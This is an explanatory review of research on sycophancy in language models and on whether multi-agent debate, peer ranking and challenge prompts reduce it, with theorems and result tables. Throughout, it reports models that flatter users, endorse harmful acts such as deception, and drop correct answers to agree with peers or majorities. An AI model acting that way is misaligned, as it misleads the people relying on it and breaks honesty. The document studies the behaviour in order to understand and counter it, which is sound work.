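# Multi-agent debate and peer ranking as remedies for sycophancy in language-model agents

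## What are these schemes, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, even when the other party is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. Developers also run these models as agents, which work on tasks and exchange messages with other agents built on the same model or different ones. Some remedies for sycophancy have several agents answer the same question, then read, rank and criticise one another's work. The designers hope that the answer this process selects will be true more often than the answer of a single sycophantic model. However, agents can also be sycophantic towards one another.

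A school arithmetic problem shows how an agent can give up a correct answer to agree with a peer. The problem is a sample question in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), a study of debates between models. One party venue charges a flat $200, and the host must spend another $5 per guest on food. A second venue charges $25 per guest with food included. At how many guests do the two cost the same? Suppose one agent writes 200 + 5n = 25n and gets 10. Its peer forgets the food, divides 200 by 25 and says the answer is clearly 8. The program running the debate shows each agent the other's solution and prompts it for an updated answer, "using the reasoning from other agents as additional advice", in the wording of the study's prompt. The first agent replies that its peer has made a good point about the price per guest and changes its answer to 8, so both agents now agree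 on a wrong answer.

That exchange is invented, but the pattern is familiar to people who study these systems. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater that drops a correct answer to a commonsense question to match its partner's incorrect one.

### Sycophancy, and how training encourages it

Sycophancy in the strict sense is agreeing with a user against the model's own better judgement. A model that doesn't know the right answer and accepts the user's is ignorant rather than sycophantic. To tell the two apart, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a user who endorses one option. They then count how often the model sides with the user in cases where its neutral answer differed from the user's.

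Other researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions and self-image whether or not the user has made a factual claim. They found that 11 leading models, when asked for advice, endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. They also endorsed the user's actions in 47% of statements describing harmful acts, including deception and forgery.

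The replies rarely look like flattery. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an account of the same study, describes a user who had pretended to be unemployed to a girlfriend for two years. The model answered that this seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The study's figures measure departure from human opinion. They do not show that the replies contradicted the models' own assessments, so they fit the broad sense of "sycophancy" better than the strict one.

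Companies mostly make models sycophantic by accident, through a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People are shown pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score *r*, so that the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B rises with *r*(A) − *r*(B). Training then shifts the language model toward answers with high scores.

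*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(β*r*). Here *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward answers. When a user holds a false belief, training increases sycophancy exactly when the replies that agree have a higher average *e*^(β*r*) than the replies that correct the user. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, and the average for agreeing is three times the average for correcting, it agrees 43% of the time afterwards. The increase in percentage points is largest when the model was already unsure. With the same averages, a model that was surer of its facts and agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3%.

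To test whether agreeing replies score higher, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

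The preference for sycophantic answers comes from people. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an influential study by Sharma and colleagues, found that five leading assistants were all sycophantic across varied writing tasks, as *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts. It also found that human raters tend to favour answers that match the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may like the reply that feels more supportive, or may share the user's misconception and mark the correction as an error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason is important, having the same person write the question and judge the answers should make matters worse.

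User preferences also encourage sycophancy. In experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants who had talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on what users like will therefore make it more sycophantic. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model had become excessively flattering.

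### Users, peers and majorities

Peer sycophancy is the same behaviour toward another agent, where an agent gives up its own answer to agree with a peer. Yao and colleagues define it as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's role in the discussion. A sycophantic debater abandons a correct position because another agent disagrees, while a sycophantic judge echoes a confident or polished argument without checking it.

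*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes this behaviour largely to the training described above, which penalises confrontational or dissenting replies. This is plausible because a peer's message reaches the model inside a prompt, much as a user's does. But it is still an inference, since the human raters were judging conversations with people, and Wynn and colleagues treat the carry-over from users to peers as a hypothesis to test.

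Conformity means adopting an answer because the majority gave it. The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated it in classic experiments in the 1950s, in which a volunteer judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this setup for language models. Six agents give the same wrong answer before the agent under study responds. The conformity rate is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly when alone but incorrectly after the other six.

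In the venue example, there was one peer and no majority, so the first agent's surrender counts as peer sycophancy rather than conformity. With six peers, the two are much harder to tell apart because both appear as a changed answer. The change may also be neither. If six competent agents have worked independently and all answer 8, an agent that answered 10 should wonder whether it made a mistake. Social psychologists distinguish going along to fit in from treating other people's answers as evidence. Only the first is a fault, but an observer who sees only the changed answer has to guess which one occurred.

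Models also sometimes change their answers merely because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by putting each agent through three versions of the second round. In one, the agent sees only its own earlier answer. In another, it also sees its peers' answers, and in the third it sees their reasoning as well. The paper counts a change as conformity only when an agent that kept its answer when it saw only that answer switches to a peer's answer after seeing what the peers chose. That peer need not be in the majority, so the definition covers peer sycophancy as well as following the majority.

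### The remedy in three parts

The composite scheme asks agents to share their results, to rank and cite one another, and to challenge what they read.

Sharing answers should give agents more information. An agent that has missed a step may find it in a peer's solution, and two agents that disagree learn at least that one of them is wrong. The usual form of sharing is multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a number of rounds, often with a majority vote at the end. An agent forum involves more agents over a longer period. It is a shared space where agents post results and read, cite, review or vote on those of others, and a few already exist. But sharing does not by itself protect against sycophancy, and in the venue example it caused the harm.

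Ranking is meant to help agents judge how much weight to give each peer's answer. An agent that knows its peer often makes arithmetic mistakes has a reason to check the peer's sum before giving way. Kasprova and colleagues try a version in which each agent sees its peers ranked by how readily they give in to users, as measured on test questions. In full peer ranking, the agents rank one another. This carries a risk, since agents that defer too easily in conversation may also defer when they vote. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) use a separately trained controller, rather than a visible ranking, to decide which peers' answers each agent reads.

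The instruction to challenge should make agents slower to agree, but its wording varies. In one prompt, Hao and colleagues tell the agent to change its answer only if it can identify a concrete reason why the first one was wrong or incomplete. Wu and colleagues ask each agent to rederive the key steps before looking at its peers' answers, and then to consider only objections that name a specific faulty number, formula or claim. Yao and colleagues write eight personas on a scale from "troublemaker", which puts independent reasoning first, to "peacemaker", which puts agreement first, and mix them in one debate. None of these instructions identifies the right answer, so an agent that follows them too zealously will also reject good corrections.

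Each part can be used alone. A developer can let agents share answers without ranking them, rank agents that never talk to one another, or tell a single model to look for faults in its own first draft. Most of the research studies one part at a time, and no one appears to have proposed all three together as a cure for sycophancy. Wynn and colleagues come closest in their closing discussion. They suggest that agents assess the soundness of one another's reasoning, that credibility scores weight the contributions, and that agents be rewarded for checking claims independently. They do not propose a forum or citation between agents. The full package combines separate proposals by different people, so a good result for one of them is not evidence that the combination works. The parts might even interfere with each other, for instance if agents learned to challenge only low-ranked peers.

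### Truth-tracking and how to measure it

A group tracks truth when its final answer depends on what is true, not on what is popular or well put. If the facts changed but each answer stayed as popular and as well put as before, a group that tracks truth would change its answer.

Wu and colleagues print a debate in which agents appear to correct a mistake by reasoning. Three agents had to work out the number of loops in a Feynman diagram, a physicist's sketch of particles interacting, from a formula containing the factor 1/(4π)⁶. One agent correctly said three. The other two said six, reading the number straight off the exponent. In the next round, one of those two cited the rule that each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so a sixth power means three loops, and changed its answer. The last agent switched a round later. A vote at the start would have returned six, but a step that anyone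 could check overturned that majority. However, the example is hand-picked, and the system's controller had kept the correct agent from seeing its peers' responses in the first round of revision. The last agent was also outnumbered two to one by the time it switched, so although it restated the rule, it may have been conforming.

Single cases will always be open to this sort of doubt, so researchers count results across many questions. The basic measure is accuracy, the share of questions on which the group's final answer matches an independent answer key. Accuracy alone can hide harmful changes when helpful ones offset them. If an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right, then reads its peers' answers and makes 10 harmful flips, from right to wrong, and 10 helpful ones, from wrong to right, its accuracy is still 70%, though it has lost one in seven of its correct answers and corrected a third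 of its mistakes. Hao and colleagues also count moves from one wrong answer to another, which look like influence but don't affect accuracy.

The flips need the right denominators, because an agent can only lose an answer it had, and can only copy a correct answer if some peer holds one. Wu and colleagues therefore use two rates:

- The harmful conformity rate takes the cases where an agent is right and the majority is wrong, and asks how often the agent joins the majority in the next round.
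- The beneficial correction rate takes the cases where an agent is wrong and the majority is right, and asks the same thing.

An agent that always joins the majority scores 100% on both the harmful and beneficial rates, while one that never changes its answer scores zero on both. Only an agent that can tell good answers from bad ones will combine a low harmful rate with a high beneficial one. Together, the two rates therefore test truth-tracking much better than agreement does, since a group of pure followers agrees after one round without learning anything from the discussion.

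All of these measures need an answer key. Test questions have one because somebody already knew the answers, but people mostly consult agents about things they don't know, such as whether a new research result holds up or whether they treated a friend badly. Wu and colleagues state that nobody can evaluate the correctness of an agent's reasoning during a debate without the true answer. The obvious substitutes are weak. A model's reported confidence is often high even when its answer is wrong, and statistical measures of how predictable a text is reflect fluency more than correctness.

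Language models can also easily produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Hao and colleagues had a model write some for one experiment. In one of them, the model reasoned symptom by symptom from a patient's week of sinus pain to a disorder of the immune system. A reader without medical training would find little to object to, and a group of agents without medical knowledge could judge the argument only by the quality of its prose and the number of its supporters.

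Even research on sycophancy can lack an answer key. Cheng and colleagues note that social sycophancy is hard to verify against any external truth, and they judged the Reddit quarrels by the crowd's verdict, so they used one kind of agreement to measure another. Kasprova and colleagues need a key to set up their tests, in which the user is always wrong, but not to score them, because they compare a model's answer under pressure with its own answer in private. Such a score can show that a model has kept its view, but a model that keeps a wrong answer scores as well as one that keeps a right answer.

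## How does a debate between agents work, and should it raise accuracy?

Most multi-agent debates follow a protocol from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). The agents are usually copies of one model, but they can still disagree because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve the same problem differently on each attempt.

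As in the venue example, each agent answers alone, then sees the others' solutions and gives an updated answer. The agents all reply at once, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds.

Du and colleagues illustrate this with a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In round one, the second agent gets 595, while the first sets up a wrong equation, tries some values and gets 225. In round two, the first agent accepts that there are 140 rubies but works out the emeralds as 2 × 140 − 35, and answers 560. In round three, it writes that it agrees with the second agent and answers 595. The debate corrected the mistake, but the first agent's final reply contains no new working, and an agent that was merely giving in could have written the same thing.

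The experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, mostly with three agents and two rounds. On 100 arithmetic expressions, a single agent got 67% right, a majority vote among three agents got 69%, and debate got 82%. On 100 grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The standard errors on the word problems were about four points, so debate's lead over voting could be due to chance. On exam questions, a single agent scored 64% and debate scored 71%, but Du and colleagues did not report a majority-vote score for that test. Current models solve such problems easily, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

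Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable", a weakness that later studies took up, and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Most debates ended in agreement, sometimes on a wrong answer that every agent confidently affirmed.

Some of debate's early lead over voting may have come from the scoring. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran a newer model on grade-school problems and extracted the final answers in two ways. With the 2023 study's method, debate beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told each agent to write its final answer in a fixed format that the scoring program could read more reliably, voting won by 94% to 89%.

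### What voting does by itself

Any test of debate needs to compare it with a majority vote, because voting helps even when the agents never communicate. Take five independent agents, each with a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. All five are right 7.8% of the time, exactly four 25.9% of the time, and exactly three 34.6% of the time, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. With eleven such agents, it would be right 75.3% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being correct, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

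When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, because the wrong votes are split. Choi and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct vote approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, provided the right answer is the single most likely one. Their formula is informative only for large groups (more than 50 agents with two options and a 60–40 split), so for a group of five it is better to add up the cases as above.

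The calculation also assumes that each agent has a 60% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. Suppose instead that a model always gets the same 60 questions out of 100 right and always misses the other 40. Five copies of it would score 60% by majority vote, the same as one copy. Real models are somewhere in between, since they share many of their errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters, *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the number of agents and ρ measures how strongly their answers are correlated. Five agents with a correlation of 0.25 are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

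### Why debate may add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues argue that voting accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gained from multi-agent debate, and that the discussion does not raise accuracy on average. They represent an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the counts.[^dcm] When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's count, regardless of the peer's reasoning.

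For example, an agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. It then reads the answer of a peer that is right with probability 0.6.

- If the peer is right, the agent has 4 counts out of 6 for the right answer, and its belief rises to 0.667.
- If the peer is wrong, the agent has 3 counts out of 6, and its belief falls to 0.5.

The expected new belief is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, which equals the agent's starting belief. In general, an agent with *S* counts and belief *p* that reads *n* replies, each right with probability *p*, has an expected new belief of (*pS* + *pn*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

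Mathematicians call such a process a martingale, a quantity that moves at random but whose expected next value is always its present value. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may change greatly in one evening but doesn't rise or fall on average. Similarly, an agent may become nearly certain of a right or wrong answer in one debate, but its belief in the right answer doesn't rise or fall on average.

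The theorem is about the beliefs of individual agents, but a user sees only the group's final answer, which can become less accurate even if the average belief stays the same. Before any discussion, the five agents above would reach a correct majority 68.3% of the time. Suppose that a debate brings them to complete agreement without changing their average accuracy. They are then all right 60% of the time and all wrong 40% of the time, so a vote is right only 60% of the time, a drop of about eight points. Accuracy falls because voting was useful only while the agents' answers were independent, and the debate removed that independence.

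The martingale result applies when an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This is true of identical agents that all read one another, but generally not of agents with different abilities. For example, if two agents with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 each start with 5 counts and read only each other's answers, the weaker agent's expected belief rises to 0.633 and the stronger agent's falls to 0.767. The average stays at 0.7, and Choi and colleagues show that the average stays the same in any fully connected group whose agents have the same total number of counts.

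Unequal totals change the result. An agent with many counts is stubborn, because one more reply hardly moves it. If the stronger agent in the last example has 50 counts instead of 5, the average belief rises from 0.7 to about 0.715. If the weaker agent has the 50 counts instead, the average falls to about 0.685. So in this model, stubbornness helps in agents that are usually right and hurts in the others.

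### What the experiments found

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a single agent, from a two-round debate in which every agent read all the others, and from a vote without debate. In the last set, the agents had to pick which of two replies people had judged more helpful and less harmful.

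| Task | Qwen alone | Qwen debate | Qwen vote | Llama alone | Llama debate | Llama vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| Grade-school maths | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| Sentence completion | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
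| Common sense | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Human preferences | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

Voting has the higher average for both models, but its whole lead for Qwen comes from the arithmetic task. Without that task, debate scores 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting remains about two and a half points ahead. Longer debates did worse. After five rounds, the Qwen average had fallen to 70.5%, below that of a single agent.

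Results were closer in tests with stronger models. With three GPT-4 agents, voting and one round of debate scored within about one percentage point of each other on all four tasks. Giving the Qwen agents different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, raised debate's accuracy on the medical questions to 84%, compared with 82% for voting. On grade-school maths, debate with a similar mix of personas reached at most 89%, compared with 94% for voting.

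To check the theorem more directly, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy from round to round and described it as essentially flat. That description fits most of the tasks, but the Qwen agents' average on formal logic fell from 49% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. On arithmetic, their average after the first round was 54%, compared with 81% for a single agent working alone. The first exchange of answers seems to have lowered accuracy substantially there, which we would not expect if debate were neutral, leaving average accuracy unchanged.

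They also tried changing how the agents update. In one version, an agent that gave a correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised the Qwen average to 83% after five rounds, well above voting, so the agents had often found right answers and then abandoned them. However, this method needs the answer key. Two other versions don't. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the majority's, and in the other, they adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both versions helped, because the majority was usually right, but they reached only about 76% in a two-round debate, just below the 76.9% from voting.

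### Confidence, criticism and a more varied start

In the counting model, every reply has the same weight. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let the weight depend on the peer's confidence. They prove that if more confident answers are more likely to be correct, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round.

The agent with 3 counts against 2 shows why. Suppose its peer is right with probability 0.6 but is more confident when right, so that a right answer adds 2 counts and a wrong one adds 1. The expected belief becomes 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.629. If the peer is more confident when wrong, so that a right answer adds 1 count and a wrong one adds 2, the expected belief falls to about 0.571. If the peer's confidence is unrelated to correctness, the expected belief stays at 0.6.

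Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. They rewarded high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones, and also rewarded agents for reaching the right answer after reading their peers' answers and scores. They then ran debates with five agents over five rounds.

The trained agents beat ordinary debate on nearly every test, but their lead over voting was usually smaller. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.0% on grade-school maths, against 90.8% for voting, and 35.0% on graduate-level science questions, against 33.5%. Llama3.1-8B gained more on the science questions, rising from 29.0% to 35.2%.

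It is unclear how much of this gain is due to confidence. The agents in the vote had received none of the extra training, part of which rewarded correct answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version to pick the best answer from its peers without any reward for confidence. Both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers. On the graduate-level questions, adding the confidence reward raised the score from 35.3% to 36.1% with Qwen and from 35.0% to 35.2% with Llama. On grade-school maths, it added four points with Qwen and made no difference with Llama.

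Debate can also change an agent's expected belief if the agent checks its peers' reasoning. Liu and colleagues add this to the counting model as a "private critique", in which the agent assigns extra counts after examining the solutions. Suppose the agent with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 against it reads one peer, then adds one count of its own, which goes to the right answer with probability 0.8. Its expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to about 0.629. The gain is (0.8 − 0.6)/7, where 7 is the new total number of counts. As the total grows, criticism of the same quality changes the belief less. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more correlated because they have been reading the same texts, so combining them in a final vote helps less. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debates often improve in the first rounds, then peak and decline.

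As a remedy, some researchers train a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions and reward it for getting the right answer after reading both. This improved debates in their tests on mathematics problems.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the answers that start the debate. Instead of taking the first five answers, they drew ten and kept five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. The share of questions on which at least one of the five was correct rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The final answers improved much less. Compared with an ordinary vote, Qwen gained 1.2 points on grade-school maths and lost 2.1 on a broad set of exam questions.

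One reason may be that selecting for variety removes correct answers as well as adding them. If eight of the ten candidates give the right answer and the other two give different wrong ones, the chosen five will contain both wrong answers and only three right ones. A random five would contain four right answers on average. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps, but their proof assumes that a debate starting with more distinct answers is at least as likely to succeed, which is most of what they needed to prove. In ordinary debates, they found a tiny positive correlation between initial variety and the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

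### The theorem that debate can beat voting

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, the answer after a debate is right more often than a majority vote on the initial answers. This result appears to contradict the martingale theorem.

Their agents are uncertain about how to interpret the task, and treat each reply as evidence about which interpretation is correct. In the venue problem from the previous section, one interpretation includes the $5 per guest for food and the other leaves it out. Suppose an agent initially considers the two equally likely. Two peers answer 8, each with brief working that is 1.5 times as likely to come from an agent that overlooked the food as from one that read the problem correctly. A third answers 10 and writes out the cost of the food, which is ten times as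 likely to come from an agent that read the problem correctly. The odds for the correct interpretation are then 10/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, so the agent should be 82% sure of it, even though a vote among the three peers would return 8.

The theorem requires at least one initial reply to come from the correct interpretation, which Hu and colleagues call a seed. It also requires the replies to be independent of one another once the interpretation is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence may fail if agents copy or refer to one another, and from the second round of a debate onwards, agents are asked to do something close to that.

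Hu and colleagues tested groups of seven agents on tasks such as judging which of two answers is better, with up to ten rounds of debate. Debate beat voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in six, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained four points on one set of judging tasks, while Llama3.1-8B lost nearly eight on a set of reasoning questions. Where debate really does worse than voting, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false.

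On one set of tasks, they also counted how many of the seven agents were right after each round. By the second round, debate had made most groups unanimous, with all seven agents right or all seven wrong.

### Why the theorems are compatible

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems describe different conditions. Choi and colleagues model agents that count every reply equally, whatever it contains, and so learn only how popular each answer is. Hu and colleagues model agents that can recognise good evidence. A reply has more influence on these agents if it fits the correct interpretation better, and at least one reply does. Confidence scores and private criticism are ways to move agents from the first condition towards the second.

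Neither theorem covers an agent that finds wrong arguments more convincing than right ones. In the venue example, an agent that misjudged the quality of a fluent defence of the answer 8 could treat it as ten-to-one evidence. Beliefs would then move away from the truth, and real agents do sometimes drop right answers for wrong ones.

Yoa and colleagues conclude that a system should debate only when debate is likely to help. In their design, a lead agent answers first. It consults peers, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest low confidence. They report accuracy similar to a full debate's, with about 1.3 times the computation of a single agent.

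*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference in accuracy between debate and a vote into three parts. The first is the questions on which a minority of agents had the right answer and the debate recovered it. The second is the questions on which no agent had the right answer at first but the debate found it. The third, which is subtracted from the sum of the other two, is the questions that the vote would have got right and the debate got wrong.

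Du and colleagues give an example in which debate led a model to a correct answer that neither model had given at first. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% done, her computer takes 20 minutes to restart, and she has to begin the download again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT first answered 120, and Bard, an early Google chatbot, answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT answered 160. A vote on the two first answers could not have produced this result.

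Recovering correct minority answers could raise accuracy more. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) ran debates among three different models on six sets of questions, and found that recovering every correct minority answer would have raised accuracy by ten percentage points. But the minority was right in only about one in four of the cases where the models disagreed, so an agent that always sided with it would usually have been wrong.

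Zhao and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate, as the martingale theorem predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B did better with debate than with a vote. In their main comparison, which gave both methods a similar amount of computing, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote among 20 answers. Most of that gain came from 60 questions on moral judgements, where accuracy was 50% with debate and 30% with a vote. On the other seven sets of questions, the average gain was 0.8 points.

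All of these models assume that agents change their minds in response to their peers, but some recent agents hardly do. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 questions of political and social opinion. Telling the agents to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement they expressed, but in 92 to 97% of comparisons their final choice was the same as their first. These questions had no right answers, so the agents may have had little reason to change their choices. If they change their answers just as rarely on factual questions, a vote after the debate will give almost the same answers as a vote before it and will take much more computation.

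[^dcm]: Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are the counts, then draws its answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, each answer's chance is its share of the counts.

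## Do agents give in to one another?

Small language models often abandon right answers after reading their peers' answers, and a group of them can become less accurate as the discussion goes on. The stronger models of late 2026 also move towards the majority, at least when its answer seems plausible to them. It is harder to show that the agents are giving in rather than learning from one another.

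### Debates that lower accuracy

Wynn and colleagues ran three-agent debates that mixed models of different ability. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest, Llama-3.1-8B was in the middle, and Mistral-7B was the weakest. The agents answered common-sense questions, exam questions and grade-school maths problems, then revised their answers over two rounds. The researchers drew 100 questions from each set five times and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a majority vote after the debate. The table shows the percentage of correct votes before and after the debate for five of the ten groups of agents.

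| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered the score in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten on common sense. Accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. A group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent lost seven to eight points on every task and scored lower than a Llama agent working alone. Groups of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent lost much less, at most 2.2 points, which is close to the margin of error.

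Overall, the agents made more harmful flips than helpful ones, and harmful flips were more common in the second round than in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. But the larger number of harmful flips doesn't prove that agents prefer bad arguments. GPT-4o-mini gets about three-quarters of the common-sense questions right, so if it changed one in ten of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected one in ten of its wrong answers, it would make three harmful flips for every helpful one.

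Wynn and colleagues also tried to give agents an incentive to be right, telling each one that it would receive a fixed payoff for every correct answer and should maximise its total. The idea came from political science, where cash bonuses make partisans answer factual questions more accurately. The prompt did not significantly reduce harmful flips, which in many cases became more common. Perhaps the agents gave in out of a trained habit that a promised payoff doesn't affect, or perhaps they found the wrong reasoning convincing.

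### Ten copies of one model

Some of those flips might have happened without any peers, simply because someone asked the agents again. *The Cost of Consensus*, by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, has controls for this. They formed teams of ten copies of one model and had every agent answer alone, then revise twice, under three conditions:

- In the debate, each agent saw its own previous answer and the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
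- In self-correction, each agent got the same request to revise, with its own previous answer but nothing from peers. Comparing this with the debate isolates the effect of adding peers' messages.
- In the noise condition, each agent saw its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. This made the prompt longer and filled it with other agents' writing, so a comparison with the debate shows whether it helps for that writing to be about the question.

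In all three, the team chose its answer by vote. The maths problems were grade-school questions with the numbers replaced by large, unusual ones, and the exam questions came from difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the last round, with a single agent's first attempt for comparison.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
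|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Exams | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Exams | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exams | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's maths accuracy compared with a single attempt, but agents that never communicated gained slightly more. Debate scored below self-correction in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Qwen also benefited more from being shown reasoning about unrelated problems than about the problem it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful examples of arithmetic.

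Working alone did not always produce higher scores than debate. When the researchers made Qwen's answers more random, its exam score after self-correction fell to 60.0%, compared with 61.7% for debate, though this difference could be due to chance.

Bertalanič and Fortuna distinguish three ways debate fails, the first of which is that agents adopt the majority answer. In the last round, up to 85.5% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. The researchers describe these agents as abandoning their own reasoning, but the figure appears to include agents that held the common answer all along. It comes from Qwen on the exam questions, where 87.2% of agents already agreed with their team's most common answer before reading any of their peers' answers. Among agents shown answers to unrelated questions, the figure was about 25%, the rate expected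 by chance on four-option questions.

The increase in agreement is better evidence of conformity. After the last round of exam questions, 79.6% of Llama agents in the debate agreed with their team's most common answer, compared with 64.0% in self-correction, but the debating teams were no more accurate.

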